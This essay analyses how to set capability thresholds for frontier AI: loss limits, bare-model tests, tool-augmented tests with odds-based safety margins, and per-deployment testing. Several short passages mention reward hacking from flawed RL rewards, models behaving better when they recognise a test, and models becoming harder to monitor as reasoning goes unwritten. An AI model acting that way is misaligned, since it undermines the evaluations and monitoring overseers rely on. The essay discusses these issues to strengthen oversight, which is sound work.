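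Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit just below that level would have restricted almost none of the company's progress in those years. In 2026, loss has fallen much faster without an equal acceleration in measured ability. A given drop in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

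Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. The model might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers wouldn't notice, because they don't pay for low loss.

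*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once. It is less clear whether a developer is cheating if it starts training models to predict several tokens at a time, since it might have a good reason to do so.

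Even honest figures from two companies aren't comparable at present. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's code, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. If these losses were on a single scale, Claude 1, a 2023 model with a loss of 0.313, would be far ahead of Astra. This looks fixable, since Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts.

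The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. As evidence, Kaplan cites misbehaviour scores from an automated audit of four models. Lower scores are better, and they fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

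This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour. There is also a risk in the other direction, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

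#### How much a limit on loss could still do

Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside loss, and he listed the neglect of later training as a weakness of the proposal. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is therefore an argument against using loss alone. How serious this weakness is depends on how fast models could improve while their loss stayed the same.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when pretraining loss is held fixed. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models with the same loss improved 52% as fast (95% confidence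 interval: 35% to 75%).

If the same holds for closed models, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the rate of progress. The choice of test text made little difference to this result, which also supports using a shared set. But Ivanov warns that the trend may not carry over to the leading companies, because a company that couldn't lower its loss would have more staff and computers to spend on later training, so it might improve faster than these models did.

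Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that a limit on loss would be good but less good than other ways to slow AI development. They think today's pretrained models may already be strong enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them and could advance very quickly if someone lifted or broke the limit. They would therefore restrict research into such methods. They would also want an independent body, which Pachocki's essay doesn't name, to judge compliance.

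#### Whether the objection extends to tools

Kaplan's figures concern later training, not tools. GPT-4o and o1 are different trained models, so the 15.5-point difference between them doesn't show how much either would gain from a search engine or a better scaffold.

The reasoning behind the first objection also applies to tools, though. Pretraining loss is fixed once pretraining ends, so nothing people add afterwards can change it. GPT-6 Astra had the same loss in both of its ARC-AGI-3 set-ups. O’Shei (2026) adds in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss can't show what an agent will do when someone gives it an API key, the credential that lets a program use an online service.

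The third objection applies only partly to scaffolds. A company under a limit on loss would probably work harder on its scaffolds as well as on reinforcement learning. But Kaplan's concern is that flawed rewards change the model's behaviour, and a new scaffold doesn't change the model's weights.

A limit on pretraining loss risks false negatives for models like o3 and false positives for models like GPT-4.5. The developer would have to do the testing, because outsiders seldom get access to the raw pretrained model. Auditors could check the work if they could read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal hidden abilities. A new pretraining run would trigger another measurement, but a new tool or a new round of reinforcement learning would not.

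### The bare trained model

Testing the bare model after all its training avoids Kaplan's first objection, because the score includes whatever reinforcement learning added. It also keeps much of the simplicity of a limit on loss. The developer controls the weights, so nobody else can change the result by publishing a new program. Evaluators can give two companies' models the same prompts and repeat the test a year later.

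A high score from a bare model is also hard to dispute. If the model meets a threshold for dangerous ability on its own, the evaluator doesn't have to wonder whether an unusual scaffold produced the result. Some scaffolds lower a model's score, but someone misusing the model can leave those out.

Kaplan wants developers to track a general index of ability after training, and argues that such an index is harder to game than loss because a company could look weaker on it only by making its product worse, which would lose it customers, or by lying, which an auditor might discover. But a company could more easily look weaker by testing the model with a poor prompt or a small budget and reporting the result accurately. Meta's researchers got scores near zero from GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 without meaning to underestimate it.

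Index scores also depend on the set-up. On Anthropic's version of the index, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in the publicly available ones. Some of the three-point difference may therefore come from the configuration.

The main objection to a threshold on the bare model is that hardly anyone with a serious purpose uses a model that way. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) listed tool use and retrieval (looking up documents for the model) among the ways to improve performance without necessarily using more training compute. A bare model can't complete a task that requires running a program or logging in to a server.

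Tools add different amounts for different models and tasks, so regulators can't reliably account for them by setting a lower threshold for the bare model based on what tools usually add. A Python interpreter helped Codex far more on problems with large numbers than on ordinary ones. On Meta's buffer-overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same without tools but far apart with them, so no threshold on the scores without tools could sensibly have separated the two models.

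Testing the model alone is more useful when the danger comes mainly from what the model knows. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added only 5.5 points to Claude Fable 5's score, so its score without tools was a good guide to its score with them. Tools might likewise add less on a test of whether a model can explain a dangerous laboratory method than on a hacking exercise, but an evaluator would have to try some tools to find out.

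Applying the threshold to the model alone mostly risks false negatives. It can also produce false positives if a company sells the model only in a product with effective safeguards. Any outside group with ordinary access could run the tests, as long as the company isn't running tools or other models behind its interface. Only new weights would require a retest, which makes the rule easy to follow but means it doesn't account for better scaffolds.

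### The model with the best known tools, plus a margin

Skilled attackers can choose their own tools, so a test meant to cover them should include the best tools available. But an evaluator can use only the tools that exist at the time of the test, and people may use the model for years afterward. A safety margin allows for the scaffolds they will write in that time.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model scores 35% with the best scaffold known. Its odds of success are 35/65, or 0.54. If better scaffolds double the odds to 1.08, its score will rise to 1.08/2.08, or about 52%. An evaluator who expects gains of that size should treat the model as having already crossed the threshold.

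More generally, if the threshold is *T* and future scaffolds may multiply the odds by *k*, the evaluator should act once the measured score reaches

T / (T + k(1 − T))

| Threshold | Act at, if odds may double | Act at, if odds may triple | Act at, if odds may rise fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 80% | 67% | 57% | 44% |

An odds-based margin is more sensible than a fixed number of points because it never predicts a score above 100%. But it can mislead if the evaluator applies it to a benchmark's average. If the 35% comes from a test in which half the tasks have a 5% chance of success and the other half have a 65% chance, doubling the odds on every task raises those chances to 9.5% and 78.8%. The new average is 44%, so the model stays below the threshold. With enough repeated runs, the evaluator should apply the margin to each task and then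 average the results.

#### How large the margin should be

Past cases give very different values of *k*. If we treat scores as chances of success, Naptime multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's odds on the buffer-overflow tests by about 120 with one try. METR found no significant improvement when it moved strong models from its own scaffolds to commercial coding agents. The main reason for the difference is that METR started from capable scaffolds, while the Naptime comparison started from Meta's prompt, which allowed no tools.

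The margin should therefore be smaller when the evaluator has already worked hard on elicitation. This gives companies a reason to test their models properly instead of relying on a quick test. It also means regulators shouldn't fix a single value of *k* for all evaluations.

Nobody knows how much future scaffolds will add to a model's performance, so the right margin is hard to set. A small margin may miss a dangerous model, and a margin large enough to cover every conceivable scaffold would catch almost every model. For example, if the margin assumes that scaffolds multiply the odds of success by five, a model that succeeds on one task in six would already reach a 50% threshold.

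Eli and Joel, writing for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to forecast how quickly gains from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning accumulate on top of a given model. They extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues that expressed such gains as equivalent increases in training compute. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data weren't good enough. They called for experiments on how well different improvements combine, and for tests on tasks related to dangerous abilities instead of general averages.

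Ivanov's more recent estimate of a related quantity, 6.9 points a year, is a poor basis for this kind of margin. It compares different models with equally good pretraining, and most of the gain probably comes from improvements in later training. To estimate the effect of scaffolds, an evaluator would have to keep a model's weights fixed and test it every few months with the best scaffold then available. They could start with open-weight models from previous years, whose weights haven't changed.

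Until such data exist, an evaluator can state the assumptions behind a margin. If scaffolds doubled a model's odds every year, the model at 35% would reach 50% after about 11 months. If they doubled the odds every three years, it would take about 32 months. For a given rate, the margin depends on how long the test result has to remain valid.

#### Weights that nobody can recall

When someone publishes a better scaffold, a company that runs a model on its own computers can strengthen the safeguards, remove a tool or withdraw the model. Nobody can do this once the public has downloaded the weights or a thief has copied them. A retest would show that the model had crossed the threshold, but too late for any decision about its release to make a difference.

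Eli and Joel argue that any risk assessment of open, stolen or leaked models should include later improvements for this reason. For a hosted model, the margin has to last only until the next scheduled test. For released weights, it has to cover all the years in which people might misuse them, and it should also allow for fine-tuning, since anyone with the weights can train them further.

The required margin has some limit, because attackers have less reason to build an elaborate scaffold around an old model as stronger ones become available. If a newer model can be used to do the same harm with less effort and has equally weak safeguards, the old model adds little danger. A developer could use this argument to justify a release, but would be relying on forecasts about both scaffolds and other companies' models.

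#### Who tests, and how often

This position produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, particularly for models that never make the expected gains. It also requires the most from evaluators, who need people able to build scaffolds as well as a skilled attacker could, large token budgets, and access to the model without its safeguards. The developer has all of these but also a reason to prefer a low score. Kaplan supports embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test the strongest internal models before release.

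New weights, a major new tool or a much better public scaffold should trigger a retest, and the margin has to apply to the new score as well. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the margin allows for a doubling of the model's odds of success. A model that scores 30% passes, because doubling its odds would take it to only 46%. Six months later, a new scaffold raises its score to 40%. That is still below the threshold, but another doubling would take it to 57%, so a company that expects further gains of that size should now add the safeguards.

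### Each deployed system

The same model may answer questions about train times in one product and control a company's bank account in another. Cohere argues in its paper that a model's risk is affected by both the context in which it is deployed and the work done to make it safe. A threshold on each deployed system could account for both factors. It would impose few restrictions on the train service and strict ones on the agent with the bank account, even though they share the same weights.

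O'Shei suggests that evaluators could run the agent in an isolated environment and check whether it completes its tasks, stays within its permissions and behaves safely. This comes closer to measuring actual harm than a general benchmark does, because it includes the agent's real tools and the real limits on them.

However, deployed systems change much more often than models do. A company can rewrite a prompt or add a tool in an afternoon, whereas the EU code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. A product that changed every week would be about four versions ahead by the time evaluators finished. A regulator responsible for 50 such products would have 2,600 versions a year to consider.

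Many parties also build these systems, including small firms and individuals who have never run a safety evaluation. The most worrying builders wouldn't submit their systems for testing. A criminal who builds a hacking scaffold around an open-weight model has deployed a system, but regulators will learn about it only after an attack, if at all. Rules for deployed systems may therefore work well for honest companies but miss dangerous systems where deliberate misuse is the main concern.

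Retesting could be kept manageable by requiring it only when a system gains a new kind of access. A firm could change its prompts freely but would have to test again before letting the system send payments, use staff passwords or write to a live database. Firms already need to know which accounts their software can use, so new access is much easier to check for than a change in ability.

The rule would miss some important changes, though. For example, one extra sentence in Naptime's prompt greatly raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score, with no new tool or permission. A firm would also have to run regular tests and monitor what the agent does in use.

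The firm that deploys the system would do most of this testing, since it knows what the agent can access. It often can't inspect the model, which another company may update without much notice. The model's developer would have to tell its customers about updates and share enough test results for them to judge whether their own tests still apply.

### Combining the measures

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking models' general ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research. He would combine these measurements with embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a company uses a new internal model for capabilities research. Larsen and colleagues likewise accept limits on loss as one part of a larger set of rules.

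A policy that combines several measures needs a rule for cases where they give conflicting results. For example, a model might be within the agreed limit on loss and score low without tools, but cross a hacking threshold when run in a good scaffold. If a company could choose which result to rely on, adding more measures would weaken the rules.

It makes more sense to use the early measures to trigger precautions but not to rule out danger. The first measure is loss, which could lead a company to pause before it starts reinforcement learning. A high score from the bare model would be enough to require safeguards, while a low score would lead to tests with tools. For a dangerous ability that tools could improve, only a low score in those tests, with the margin added, should count as evidence that the model is below the threshold. Tests of each deployed system would then determine what access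 that product could have, but would not change the decision about whether the model itself needs protection from theft or misuse.
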